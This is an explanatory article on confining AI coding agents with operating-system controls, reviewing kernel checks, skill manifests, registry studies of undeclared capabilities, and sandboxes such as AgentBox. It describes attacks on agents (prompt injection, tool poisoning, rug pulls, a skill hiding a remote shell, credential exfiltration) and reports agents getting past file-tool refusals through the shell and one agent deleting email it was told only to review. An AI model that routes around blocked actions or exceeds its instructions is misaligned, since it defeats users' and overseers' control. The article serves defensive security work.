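# Enforcing AI agents' permissions with operating-system controls

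## Agents, processes and system calls

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act on a computer by reading and writing files, running commands, fetching web pages and calling remote services. People who install an agent usually want to limit what it may do, and the obvious way is to list what it may and may not access, such as particular folders and servers. The list has no effect unless a program compares each attempted action with it and blocks those it does not permit. The agent must also have no way to bypass or rewrite that program. Operating systems have enforced such limits on human users since the shared computers of the 1960s, and most of the tools they use for this are older than language models.

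Applying those tools to agents requires some vocabulary, which a simple example can introduce. A developer has an agent write up some findings, then types "save this report to a file".

### From the model's output to the disk

A model on its own only produces text, and the program around it carries out any actions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls this program the harness, the layer that provides the tools and manages the text the model receives. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are both harnesses.

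*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the Codex harness handles a request. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's message, the earlier conversation and a description of each available tool. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to read a file, run a command or use a service. The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer.

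For the report, the tool call might be a short record that names the tool ("shell"), the command to run and the folder to run it in. Nothing on the disk has changed yet, and if the harness discarded the record, there would be no file.

If it does not, the harness starts a process, which is a running program with its own memory and an identity that the kernel keeps on record. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls access to files, network and processes. On Linux, a process creates another by copying itself with the system call fork, and the copy then usually loads a different program with execve. Each process has a number and a record of its parent's number, so the processes that the harness starts, and any that those start in turn, form a tree under it. Many harnesses also have a built-in tool for writing files, and the harness's own process may do that writing without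 starting a new one.

Either way, a process can't access the disk directly. It has to make a system call, which *syscalls(2)* in the Linux man-pages defines as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". To save the report, the process calls openat with a path, flags (create the file, open it for writing) and the permissions a new file should have. The kernel follows the path, checks whether the process is allowed to create or open the file, and returns either an error or a file descriptor, which Debian's *OPEN(2)* describes as a small nonnegative integer for use in later calls. The process then calls write with that integer and the bytes of the report.

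A refusal returns by the same route. The kernel returns an error number, the command turns it into a line such as "Permission denied", and the harness adds that line to the prompt, so the model receives the refusal as text. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a real difference from an ordinary program, which receives an error code with a fixed meaning. The model picks its next action from all the text it has, including the error, and a refusal doesn't prevent it from trying another way to do the same thing.

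### Whose rights the process uses

At the openat call, the kernel checks the process's identity against the file's ownership and permissions. Linux represents each user as an integer. A process has several of these user IDs, and the effective user ID normally determines what it may access. A file has an owner, a group and nine permission bits, three each for the owner, the group and everybody else. According to the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*, the first three bits apply when the process's effective user ID equals the file owner's ID. The developer owns the project folder and may write to it, so the kernel creates the report.

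The process gets the developer's ID from its parent. A child process receives copies of its parent's user and group IDs, as the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)* explains, and loading a new program does not change the real user ID. Loading a program can change the effective ID, mainly for programs that an administrator has specially marked, such as sudo. Otherwise, the login shell has the developer's ID, the harness inherits it from the shell, and every command the harness runs inherits it in turn, with the same rights unless somebody adds a step to reduce them.

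The kernel therefore treats a file deletion by the agent the same as one by the developer. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent has access to any command the user could run. On a typical developer's machine, that gives it access to login keys for other servers, cloud credentials and every other project on the disk. Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI and found that under all three, a process could read another process's environment variables, where programs often keep secret keys, if both processes belonged to the same user. Linux in its usual configuration also makes no per-user check on outgoing network connections.

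Li and colleagues describe this as running "at ring 0", after the most privileged mode of a processor. The phrase is an analogy and overstates things slightly, since the agent's processes are ordinary user processes and the kernel still keeps them out of files that belong to the administrator. What is missing is any lower level of privilege inside the user's own account. Sub-agents, which a main agent starts to handle part of a task, do not supply one. In the same tests a sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could, in 45 runs out of 45. (There the harness hands down its own permission settings. The kernel's inheritance of user IDs happens underneath, regardless.)

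Add-ons run other people's code in the same process tree. A skill is an installable package of instructions and scripts, and its scripts run as children of the harness like any other command. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for describing and calling them. Some MCP servers run on remote machines, but a local one is normally another child process with the developer's ID. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. If the agent saves the report through an MCP server, the sandbox doesn't restrict that write.

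### Least privilege and the reference monitor

Giving every program all of the account's permissions violates what Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called least privilege. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper's first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, explains that this limits the damage from accidents and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody has misused a privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to deny access by default and list the exceptions, because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed for a long time.

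Saving the report requires permission to create one file in one folder and to run the small program that writes it. It doesn't require network access or login keys.

In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain why it is harder to grant only the necessary permissions to agents than to phone apps. An app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions in advance and an analyst can compare the list with the code. An agent has no fixed job or code, and the permissions it needs can change with each request. In their example, a user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site where programmers share code and track problems. The agent needs write access to one comment box. When the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs no write access. The researchers write that wiping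 the agent's context and working out a new policy for each task would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had gathered so far.

This is a serious problem for an agent that works inside a web browser, but it seems milder for one that works on files. The project folder roughly matches what most coding tasks need, and even a limit as coarse as confining the agent to that folder blocks access to the login keys.

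Least privilege determines how much a program should be allowed to do, but not what kind of mechanism can enforce that limit. The standard answer to the second question comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel was concerned about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run programs on it. An agent that reads web pages closely fits this description, because it has a legitimate account but some of the text steering it comes from strangers.

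The panel's remedy was a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. Anderson set it three tests:

- It must be tamper proof.
- It must always be invoked, with no route around it.
- It must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely.

Anderson then applied these tests to a Honeywell machine of the day. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to go through the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, so the machine failed the second test. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would fail the third test, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

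### In the prompt, in the harness or in the kernel

Take the rule "write only inside the project folder". It could live in any of three places, and Anderson's tests separate them fairly well.

Codex does put a rule of this kind in the prompt. Bolin describes a message that lists the folders the agent may write to, whether it has network access, and when it should ask the user. This is useful because a model with that information attempts fewer actions that will be blocked. But Li and colleagues argue that such a rule fails all three tests as enforcement. The model may not follow it. The rule is in the same stream of text as the files and web pages the agent reads, any of which can contain a sentence that overrides it. And nobody can verify in advance what a neural network will do with a given sentence. The rule can also get lost, because when a conversation outgrows the space available, the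 harness replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may drop out. Better training makes the model more likely to follow the rule, but the rule still fails as enforcement. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a monitor correctly denies access 99% of the time, an attacker needs only the other 1%.

A rule in the harness is ordinary code that runs whatever the model outputs. In Claude Code's Manual mode, for example, the harness asks the user before file edits and shell commands. Li and colleagues judge that hooks, which are checks that intercept tool calls, resist both tampering and bypass, but this seems generous. The harness checks the tool call, but once it approves a shell command, no harness code inspects the system calls made by the programs that command starts. The researchers' own experiments also suggest that hooks can be bypassed,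 since the shell completed a write that the file tool had refused. The harness also runs under the developer's user ID and keeps its settings in files that this ID can change. Some harness checks are themselves models. In Claude Code's Auto mode, now the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions, a classifier reviews most actions, so the 1% problem applies again.

The kernel does much better on the second test. A process has to make a system call to open a file, start a program or open a network connection. A kernel rule on those calls therefore applies to the file tool, the shell, a skill's script and a compiler three levels down the process tree, provided the rule covers the whole tree. The kernel also runs in a processor mode that ordinary processes cannot enter, and they cannot write to its memory.

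It does badly on the third. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, which makes Anderson's Honeywell system look tiny. Li and colleagues nonetheless give sandboxes on the host machine full marks for being verifiable, because they ask whether one can check the *policy* in advance. That is a reasonable thing to want, but it is an easier test than Anderson's. (Li and colleagues point to seL4, a small kernel, as evidence that the strict version is achievable. Developers' laptops do not run on it.)

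Kernel enforcement is only as strong as the rule being enforced, and by default the kernel gives an agent the same rights as the user who runs it. File permissions are what Saltzer and Schroeder call discretionary, meaning that the creator of a file can change them. If a developer marks a file read-only, an agent running as the developer can remove the mark with one system call. To set a rule the agent cannot undo, the developer can run the agent under a different user ID and use access control lists to specify what that user may access. Alternatively, the process can use Landlock or seccomp filters to give up rights permanently before the agent's commands start.

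Another limit is that Linux checks a file's permissions when a process opens it, and later writes rely on the descriptor. If the developer tightens the report's permissions while the agent has it open, the agent can keep writing to it. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a check on every access, and were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check.

### What reaches the kernel, and what does not

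A kernel rule can use only the information that arrives with a system call or that the kernel already holds.

| Question about the action | What the kernel has to go on |
|---|---|
| Which program is acting, and for whom? | Process number, parent's number, user and group IDs |
| What is it trying to do? | The system call and its flags, such as "create" or "write" |
| To which file? | The path, and the owner and permissions of the file it leads to |
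| To which machine? | A network address and port |
| What is in the data? | A run of bytes, with no interpretation |
| Did the user ask for this? | Nothing |
| What is it for? | Nothing |

Christodorescu and colleagues use the established term "semantic gap" for the distance between the low-level operations a system can check and the intentions people care about. Their GitLab task illustrates this gap. The kernel can't distinguish posting a comment on issue 745 from deleting the whole project, because it handles both as encrypted bytes going to the same address. A rule that distinguishes them has to apply at a higher level, where the web request is still readable.

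The last two rows matter most for an agent because its instructions come from many sources. The openat call is identical whether the developer asked for the file or a web page contained a sentence telling the agent to write it. An agent that follows the web page's instruction is what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that a third party induces to use somebody else's authority. A kernel rule cannot detect this, but it can limit what the agent is able to do. An agent confined to the project folder cannot open a login key stored elsewhere, so it cannot copy the key into the report. It can still overwrite last week's report with nonsense, because that file is in the folder.

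## Why declaring a permission is not enough

The natural source for kernel rules is a list of the access that each piece of software needs. A permission declaration, also called a manifest, is such a list in a form that programs can read. Suppose the developer in the earlier example installs a skill that formats reports. Its manifest might list only reading the project folder and writing to a subfolder called "reports". If the skill's script then sends the finished report to a stranger's server, the manifest doesn't stop it, because the script runs with the developer's user ID and the kernel doesn't read manifests.

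### The author of the list is the party it limits

Whoever writes a skill normally writes its manifest too. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a ranking of risks from a non-profit foundation for software security, lists false manifests under "Insecure metadata". The publisher types in the skill's name, description, permissions and risk rating, and nobody validates them. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a publisher declares that a skill uses no network, but its script contacts an outside server.

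OWASP's "Over-privileged skills" covers skills with broader permissions than their job requires. It gives the example of a weather skill that reads the file where an agent keeps all its API keys, the secret strings that let programs use private or paid services. Excess permissions can cause harm even if the skill's author isn't malicious. If a skill has administrator access to a database but only looks things up, a stranger whose text reaches the agent can try to get the agent to use the rest of that access. OWASP's advice includes enforcing permissions at runtime, not just declaring them.

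The ranking is at version 0.5 and relies on its contributors' judgement and on incidents that other people reported, so it is better evidence that these things happen than of how often they do. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) gives evidence of frequency by comparing what skills declare with what they do across a whole registry. Wu, Li and Liu all work at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for agents. Its research group, Unit 42, published a shorter account, *Trust No Skill*.

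The researchers downloaded 49,943 skills in early 2026 from the public registry for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They described each skill with two sets, both drawn from one vocabulary of 29 capabilities such as writing files, reading credentials and sending web requests. Set D holds what the skill's metadata declares, and set A holds what its code and instructions do. Ordinary parsers read the structured fields and the code, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the prose. The two sets can differ in two ways:

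- A \ D contains capabilities that the skill uses without declaring them.
- D \ A contains capabilities that it declares and never uses.

Wu and colleagues counted 250,706 differences, of which 135,187 were undeclared capabilities. They found at least one difference in 80.0% of skills, excluding differences that their clustering program couldn't group with others. The figure rises to 91.0% when those differences are included and skills that share a name are counted separately.

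Not all of the 80% have false permission lists, because D includes whatever the model gathered from a skill's description. A skill whose author forgot to mention that it runs a shell command therefore counts as a mismatch. Some of the mismatches are also doubtful. Two people checked a sample of 150, and the evidence supported between 88% and 98% of the 122 that both could decide. But two language models that had played no part in the extraction upheld only 61% of the capability claims in a separate sample, and 29% of all the differences rest on prose alone, with no code to check them against.

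Wu and colleagues attribute 81.1% of the mismatches they could classify to oversight, such as poor documentation and leftovers from templates, and 18.9% to hostile intent. Nobody validated these labels, and the hostile share looks high. The same classifier marks 8.8% of the skills as malicious, whereas OWASP cites a study by Liu and colleagues that examined 98,380 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed 157 as malicious, under 0.2%. The first rate is about fifty times the second, though the studies used different samples and standards of proof. It seems safer to conclude that many skills do things their metadata omits, mostly because authors face no consequences for omissions.

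Some registries do collect proper permission lists. Tank, an open-source package manager for skills that began in February 2026, requires authors to list the web domains a skill may contact, the files it may read or write, and whether it may start other programs. Users see this list and must confirm it before installation. If an update adds a permission, the author has to give the update a new major version number, which makes the change harder to miss. But Tank's documentation states that "runtime enforcement is not yet implemented" and that Tank relies on skills to keep to their lists.

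That still seems to be the case, judging by the project's published material. In its README of 20 May 2026, Tank (2026) describes permissions as enforced at installation and a sandbox as planned. Another page of Tank's documentation describes a sandbox that enforces permissions at run time, which contradicts the other two sources and is probably the intended design. Today the installer compares the permissions a skill declares with a budget set by the project, and a skill that exceeds the budget needs the user's approval. Tank's developers write that this feature alone would have prevented ClawHavoc, a campaign in early 2026 that put credential-stealing skills on OpenClaw's registry. That is hard to believe, because a publisher of malware can declare fewer permissions than the skill uses. Tank's separate scan, which compares the declared permissions with the skill's code, would have had a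 better chance of preventing it.

### What signing and scanning add

One remedy for permission lists written by strangers is to find out who wrote them. At the time of ClawHavoc, publishing a skill on OpenClaw's registry required only one text file and a week-old GitHub account. OWASP recommends signing every skill and update. A cryptographic signature lets an installer confirm that the holder of a particular key approved exactly these files. This makes it harder to impersonate a known publisher and lets the installer detect whether a skill was altered on its way to the user.

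A signature doesn't show what a skill does. Metere (2026) argues in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* that it proves only that some signer endorsed the skill at some time, not that the skill behaves as its manifest claims. OWASP's proposed universal manifest format has this weakness, because the skill's author fills in the risk rating and the result of the last security scan in the manifest, and then signs it. An attacker who takes over a publisher's account and key can also sign anything.

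Metere therefore proposes that each manifest record how thoroughly the skill has been verified, separately from who signed it. The levels are "unverified", "declared" (a trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches for its list), "tested" (it has also passed adversarial testing) and "formal" (it has a machine-checkable proof, which Metere calls aspirational). This is a better use of signatures, but even for a tested skill, the design keeps a gate that checks and logs each call at runtime. Verification only reduces how often the gate refers a call to a person.

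A scanner reads a skill before installation and looks for problems that signing does not detect, such as hostile code or capabilities that the manifest omits. Wu and colleagues built a detector from their two sets and tested it on 906 skills, 404 of them malicious. It caught 92.8% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the rest.

However, the researchers had generated 360 of those malicious skills with published attack methods, and only 44 came from real malware. The main version of the detector caught 28 of the 44, so a registry that depended on it would have let 16 through. A rule-based scanner caught 17, and a single reading by the same language model caught 14. When Wu and colleagues switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the detector's recall on the real samples rose to 86%, though 44 samples are too few to rank models by.

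One of the real samples is a skill for editing presentations whose metadata declares only file access. A single line in a 38-kilobyte script decodes and runs a hidden string, which gives a remote machine a command line on the user's computer. Two models judged the skill safe, one on the grounds that its functions were necessary for its job. Wu and colleagues caught it only because a fixed rule flags code that decodes text and then executes it. A kernel rule could have stopped the attack without recognising it. A presentation editor needs no network access, and if the kernel blocks its outgoing connections, the hidden code can't connect to the remote machine to receive commands.

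Attackers can also use plain-language instructions instead of code. OWASP points out that a pattern-matching scanner can find a download command in a script but not a paragraph asking the agent to fetch the same file. In one set of four malicious samples that OWASP cites, a scanner missed only the one that consisted of plain language. Scanning is still worth doing because it removes a good deal of malware before it runs and finds honest mistakes in manifests. But it gives only a one-time estimate of whether a skill is safe, and attackers can study the scanner.

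### An honest list can still be wrong when the agent acts

An honest author and a good scanner might be nearly enough for a conventional program, because the code that people inspected is the code that runs. But a skill consists partly of instructions in ordinary language, and the commands that follow from them don't exist until a model writes them. *No Attack Required* (2026), a paper on testing skills for violations of their own specifications, notes that authors also write a skill's safety limits in ordinary language. Different agents, or two runs of the same agent, may interpret these limits differently. For example, "only change files related to the task" doesn't specify which files those are.

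An agent's set of skills can also change during a task. *VeriGrey* (2026), which describes a method for finding weaknesses in agents, reports that the second most downloaded skill on OpenClaw's registry lets an agent find and add other skills on its own. Static scanners assess skills one at a time, so no scan covers the agent's final combination. One skill may have good reason to read a credentials file and another to send web requests, but an agent with both can send the credentials over the web, which neither manifest would suggest.

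A well-trained model often stays within its instructions, but not always. OWASP describes a case in which Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta AI, asked an OpenClaw agent to review an email inbox without taking any action, and the agent deleted large amounts of email before it could be stopped. No attacker was involved. Better training makes such cases rarer, but the instruction was the only protection here because the agent still had the access it needed to delete email.

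Human approval is the usual way to handle actions that nobody can list in advance. The harness shows the user a command and waits. The user can check the command against what they asked for, which a kernel enforcing fixed rules cannot do. But people stop reading the requests. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from the team that attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses, warns that developers who face constant requests get into the habit of approving them without review. Metere expects the same of any system that asks before every irreversible action. Neither source gives measurements, but the claim is plausible because people already click through cookie notices in the same way.

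NVIDIA advises against remembering a user's earlier approvals, though doing so would reduce the number of requests. A user might allow one legitimate change to the file of commands that a shell runs at startup. If the harness remembers that approval, an attacker's text can later lead the agent to change the file again without anyone being asked. NVIDIA therefore wants a fresh approval for every exception, and it keeps exceptions rare so that users aren't overwhelmed. The agent may read and write freely in its project folder, except for configuration files. An organisation can block the most sensitive files, and users can't override the block. The harness asks a person only about the remaining cases.

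Another option is to have a second model approve actions. Li and colleagues tested two such reviewers, one in Claude Code and one in Codex CLI. When they made the reviewers fail, with malformed or missing replies, the harness blocked the action in all ten combinations, as it should. On harmless actions, Codex CLI's reviewer approved 30 of 30 and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15. The researchers did not try to get harmful actions past the reviewers. Both reviewers receive text that the agent controls, so an attacker who can influence the agent may also be able to influence the reviewer.

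Every form of approval is also limited because the person or model judges the command as it appears in the tool call, and a command such as "run the tests" may start dozens of programs that the call doesn't list.

### A check in one tool does not bind the next

Coding agents write and run new programs as part of their normal work. NVIDIA wants controls in the operating system mainly because once the harness has started a subprocess (a program started by another program), "the application has no visibility into or control over the subprocess". Attackers exploit this by using a tool the harness allows to reach one it restricts. A list of permitted commands doesn't help much if one of them can start others.

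Two experiments by Li and colleagues show where current products check permissions. They tested three command-line agents, all running the model gpt-6.1-sol: Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0. Each run began in a fresh container, an isolated Linux environment, with no route to the internet and no user present.

The researchers ran the tests in two ways. In scripted runs, a script replaced the model and issued the agent's own tool calls, so the result depended only on the harness. In real-model runs, the model received a task and chose its own actions, and the researchers repeated each combination five times. They judged the outcome by inspecting the container afterwards, because tool output can mislead. In one case, a tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused. The researchers counted an action as blocked only after confirming that the agent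 had attempted it.

In the file experiment (E1), the agent had to write a marker file outside its project folder. In the network experiment (E2), it had to fetch a page from an internal host (a machine on the private network). "Bypass" in the table is the permission mode in which the harness skips its usual requests for approval.

| Test | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, scripted, file tool in bypass mode | Written | Written | Refused |
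| E1, scripted, shell in bypass mode | Written | Written | Written |
| E2, scripted, built-in fetch tool | Refused | No such tool | Refused |
| E2, scripted, shell | Reached host | Reached host | Reached host |
| E2, real model, runs that reached the host | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Gemini CLI's file tool has a path check that held in bypass mode and caught attempts to disguise the path with ".." or with a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. Its shell tool had no such check. In all five runs with a real model, the model used the shell to write the file outside the project folder. In four of those runs, the file tool had refused first, and the model responded to the error message by trying another way to complete its task, which requires no malicious intent.

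The network results follow the same pattern. Claude Code and Gemini CLI both check the host in their fetch tools, but in both, a shell command still reached the host.

In bypass mode, the user has asked for fewer checks. In the two stricter modes that Li and colleagues tested, Claude Code's approval prompt and Codex CLI's sandbox prevented the write. An appendix to the paper describes the failure more broadly, as if using a shell defeated every path check, but the results show this only in bypass mode. The prompt presumably worked because nobody was there to approve the write. Codex CLI's sandbox is a kernel mechanism, so it works without anyone's response and applies to every process the shell starts.

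Five runs give only a rough estimate of how often an event occurs. When it occurs in all n of n runs, the lower end of the Wilson 95% interval, a standard estimate of the range in which the true rate lies, is n / (n + 1.96²), or 0.57 for n = 5. An event seen in five out of five runs could therefore have a true rate of only 57%. Li and colleagues are careful to report that they saw no exception, not that a result always holds. The same method gives an upper end of 43% for Claude Code's 0 of 5. Gemini CLI's 1 of 5 could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 62%, which overlaps slightly with the range for Codex CLI.

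The scripted runs show that the unguarded route exists in these versions, so this uncertainty is only about how often a model takes it. In those five runs, Claude Code's model never attempted the connection, and no mechanism stopped it from doing so. Since all three agents used the same model, Li and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the system prompts and the available tools, though they did not separate their effects. An update to any of these could change the behaviour.

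Some planned designs would repeat the mistake. Tank's documentation proposes to enforce manifests by replacing the standard file and network functions in Python and JavaScript with versions that check the manifest. This would catch a non-malicious skill that strays outside its manifest, but the replacement functions run inside the skill's own process, where hostile code can avoid them. A skill can also contain an instruction that leads the agent to run a command with the agent's own shell tool, bypassing the replacement functions. Metere's gate has a similar weakness. It operates where the harness dispatches tool calls, and it classifies a write as reversible or not by the route the call took, without looking at the file system. Once the gate allows a call that starts a program, a lower layer has to restrict what that program does.

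### Below every program, at the moment of access

A check in the kernel covers the file tool and the shell, because both have to make system calls. NVIDIA gives the example of Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, which applies to every process inside it no matter how the process started.

When a permission is checked matters as much as where. An installer checks a skill once, and the skill may change afterwards. OpenClaw reloads skills while it is running, so according to OWASP a change to a skill's files takes effect in the middle of a session. Similarly, after a harness approves a write to a file path, another process may replace that path with a link to somewhere else before the write happens. The kernel prevents this because it checks permissions while it opens the file, and it applies the check to the file it actually reaches.

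A kernel rule achieves this only for the processes it covers, and many products leave some out. Codex sandboxes only its shell tool, which NVIDIA says is common among agents. Hooks, which can run any command, often run outside the sandbox, as do the startup scripts of local MCP servers and the scripts inside skills. NVIDIA therefore treats three restrictions as mandatory: no network connections except to known destinations, no writes outside the project folder, and no writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are. An agent that can edit its configuration can add a hook that will later run without any sandbox. NVIDIA also recommends applying the same restrictions to the whole development environment and everything it starts.

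This kind of enforcement limits harm without predicting behaviour. Wu and colleagues found 2,490 skills whose capabilities appeared to form multi-step attacks, and 70.5% of these matched one or both of two patterns. (Unit 42's summary gives an older figure of 88%.) In one, the skill reads a secret and sends it out. In the other, it takes over the agent's instructions and then sends data out. Both end in an outgoing connection, so a kernel that denies the connection stops the attack at its last step, even if the scanner detected nothing, the signature was valid and the user clicked "yes".

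The manifest still matters, because the kernel can only enforce a rule that somebody has written. In the notation of the registry study, an enforced manifest blocks everything in A \ D, the capabilities that a skill uses without declaring. If a registry enforced its existing manifests, many skills by well-meaning authors would stop working, since most of the omissions seem to be oversights. This would be inconvenient but useful, because the author would get an error and add the missing line, making the manifest accurate in that respect.

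Enforcement does not remove D \ A, the capabilities that a skill declares but never uses. Wu and colleagues counted about 115,500 of them. A permission that is too broad produces no error message. Someone other than the skill's author has to trim the list before the kernel enforces it.

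## Writing a declaration the system can enforce

A kernel can enforce a line of a manifest only if the line specifies something the kernel can compare with a system call. "Read /data" does this, because when a process tries to open a file, the kernel can check whether the file is under that directory and refuse if it isn't. "Filesystem: read" names a kind of access but no files, so the only rule anyone can derive from it is permission to read the whole disk, including login keys.

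### What the lines have to specify

The "allowed-tools" field in today's common skill format falls far short of an enforceable declaration. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness* that the field grants permissions but does not restrict them. In at least one major agent, the harness stops asking for confirmation before it uses the listed tools, and every other tool stays available. The field also has no term for reading credentials or environment variables.

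Stricter formats exist. UAAPS's *Security*, a chapter of a draft format for packaging skills and other add-ons, obliges platforms to refuse whatever a package's permission list omits. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, has a policy file with a similar purpose, which NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* documents. The two formats cover much the same ground and differ in instructive ways:

- **Paths.** OpenShell accepts only absolute paths, and it rejects "/" as a writable one. UAAPS forbids absolute paths and counts from the project folder, so that a package works on any machine. Something then has to turn the relative path into a real one before the kernel can use it.
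- **Reading and writing.** In UAAPS, permission to write includes deletion but not reading. OpenShell offers only "read_only" and "read_write", so nobody can grant writing alone.
- **Network.** Both formats list host names. In UAAPS, leaving out the network section means no network access at all.
- **Programs.** UAAPS has a switch for shell commands and an optional list of permitted programs, which it identifies by file name. That is a weak identifier, since any file can have any name, and the draft itself warns that a permitted program such as git can start others.
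- **Everything else.** Both refuse unlisted paths. OpenShell's file can also set the user the process runs as, and it rejects the administrator's ID.

A declaration also needs a rule for lines that the machine can't enforce. OpenShell relies on Landlock to enforce its paths. If the kernel lacks Landlock, the default setting ("best_effort") logs a warning and starts the agent without it, while "hard_requirement" aborts. NVIDIA considers the default right for most deployments, because a listed folder may not exist in a given container. But a missing folder and a missing enforcement mechanism are very different failures, and the default only logs a warning for either. "hard_requirement" is probably the better choice for anyone relying on the declaration. UAAPS does better by requiring platforms to warn the user at installation about any category they can't enforce, but it also makes the whole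 permission list optional.

### AgentBound: categories from the author, paths from the user

A tool's publisher can't know what folders its users have, so *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) splits the declaration in two. An MCP server's developer declares broad categories of access, and the user supplies the paths and addresses when the server starts.

The categories come from Android, where every app has a manifest of the phone features it uses. The researchers collected 16 uses of agents from 11 papers and matched each to the closest Android permissions. They compared the result with the privacy permissions in macOS, dropped entries for phone hardware such as body sensors, and merged near-duplicates. Then they added desktop matters such as environment variables and the clipboard. (Their preprint, *Securing AI Agent Execution* (2025), describes a simpler route, striking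 irrelevant entries from Android's list, but arrives at the same vocabulary.) The final list has 18 capabilities:

- files: read, write, delete
- system: read or set environment variables, run commands, manage processes
- network: outgoing connections, incoming connections, Bluetooth
- peripherals: camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture
- other: location, notifications, reading or writing the clipboard

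The running example is an agent that writes documentation for a code repository using two MCP servers, one for files and one for fetching web pages. The file server's manifest lists reading and writing. At launch, a dialog asks the user to choose a directory and an access mode for these permissions, and the user allows reading in the code folder and writing to one README file. For the web server, the user supplies the address of a documentation site. If the agent requests something outside the manifest's categories, such as environment variables, the enforcement engine aborts the execution. A manifest's author can fill in constant values ahead of time, such as the only service a server contacts, but the user must approve folders that change between runs each time.

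The engine, AgentBox, runs each server unmodified in its own Docker container. A container can access only the host folders mounted into it, so AgentBox enforces each path rule with a read-only or writable mount. It passes in only the approved environment variables. It also looks up the permitted host names and adds their IP addresses to the container's firewall, which blocks everything else. AgentBox installs the server's package from a public registry before it turns on the firewall, so the firewall does not restrict code that runs during installation.

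The researchers also built a generator to spare authors the work of writing manifests. They took the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from PulseMCP, a directory of about 6,000, and obtained usable copies of 296. For each one, gpt-5-mini read the code and documentation and drafted five manifests with a reason for every capability, and gpt-5 merged the drafts. This cost $99.25, including a second pass with Android's own vocabulary. Outgoing network access appeared in 83.1% of the manifests, reading environment variables in 79.6%, reading files in 74.1% and writing files in 49.3%. Because these capabilities are so common, the categories alone hardly distinguish one server from another, and most of the protection has to come from the paths and addresses that the user adds.

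The researchers then posted 96 of the manifests on the servers' GitHub pages and asked the developers to check them. About 74% never replied. The paper's percentages work out to 17 acceptances, 4 rejections and 4 discussions still open, so its reported accuracy of 80.9% means 17 of 21 verdicts were acceptances. The 95% Wilson interval is 60% to 92%. Developers who liked the idea may also have been more likely to reply.

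No developer named a missing capability, which the paper reports as 100% recall. That figure is doubtful, because when two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the same 96 servers, they listed 23 capabilities that the generator had missed. The generator listed only 6 that they had left out. The paper's precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.96 suggest instead that the generator added more capabilities than it missed, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The generated and handwritten manifests agreed on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions, or 96.4%, and matched completely for 28 servers. Many of those decisions are easy, though, because few servers use a camera or Bluetooth.

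For the security tests, the conference version defines five types of attack, one more than the preprint:

| Attack | How it works |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A malicious prompt leads the agent to misuse a server |
| Tool poisoning | A tool's description contains hostile instructions |
| Puppet attack | One server's description changes how the agent uses another server |
| Rug pull | A server changes its description after gaining the user's trust |
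| Application-level attack | The server's own code is hostile or has a flaw |

The researchers first wrote a server designed to steal a login key. It succeeded without a sandbox. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with the full sandbox, it couldn't open the file. They then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBox completely stopped eight and partly stopped a ninth, which combines several attacks. One of those it stopped was a map server that secretly replaces the map service's address with an attacker's. The five it missed include a clock server whose description tells the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments, which another server is allowed to make.

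Bühler and colleagues conclude that AgentBox prevents every attack that targets system resources and goes beyond the declared limits. This is close to true by definition, and the more useful result is that about nine of the 14 attacks did go beyond them. The limits were unusually good, though, because the researchers wrote the manifests for ten of these servers by hand during testing.

Sandboxing adds little delay. A sandboxed operation such as reading a file took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Debian Linux. Starting a server took about 90 to 320 milliseconds longer on the Mac and 180 to 430 on Debian, not counting the package download.

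### SkillGuard: declarations for instructions as well as code

AgentBound works because a local MCP server is a separate program that can run in a container. A skill is a mix of text and scripts rather than a separate program, so *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attaches the manifest to the skill and uses the harness's hooks to check the manifest at every tool call.

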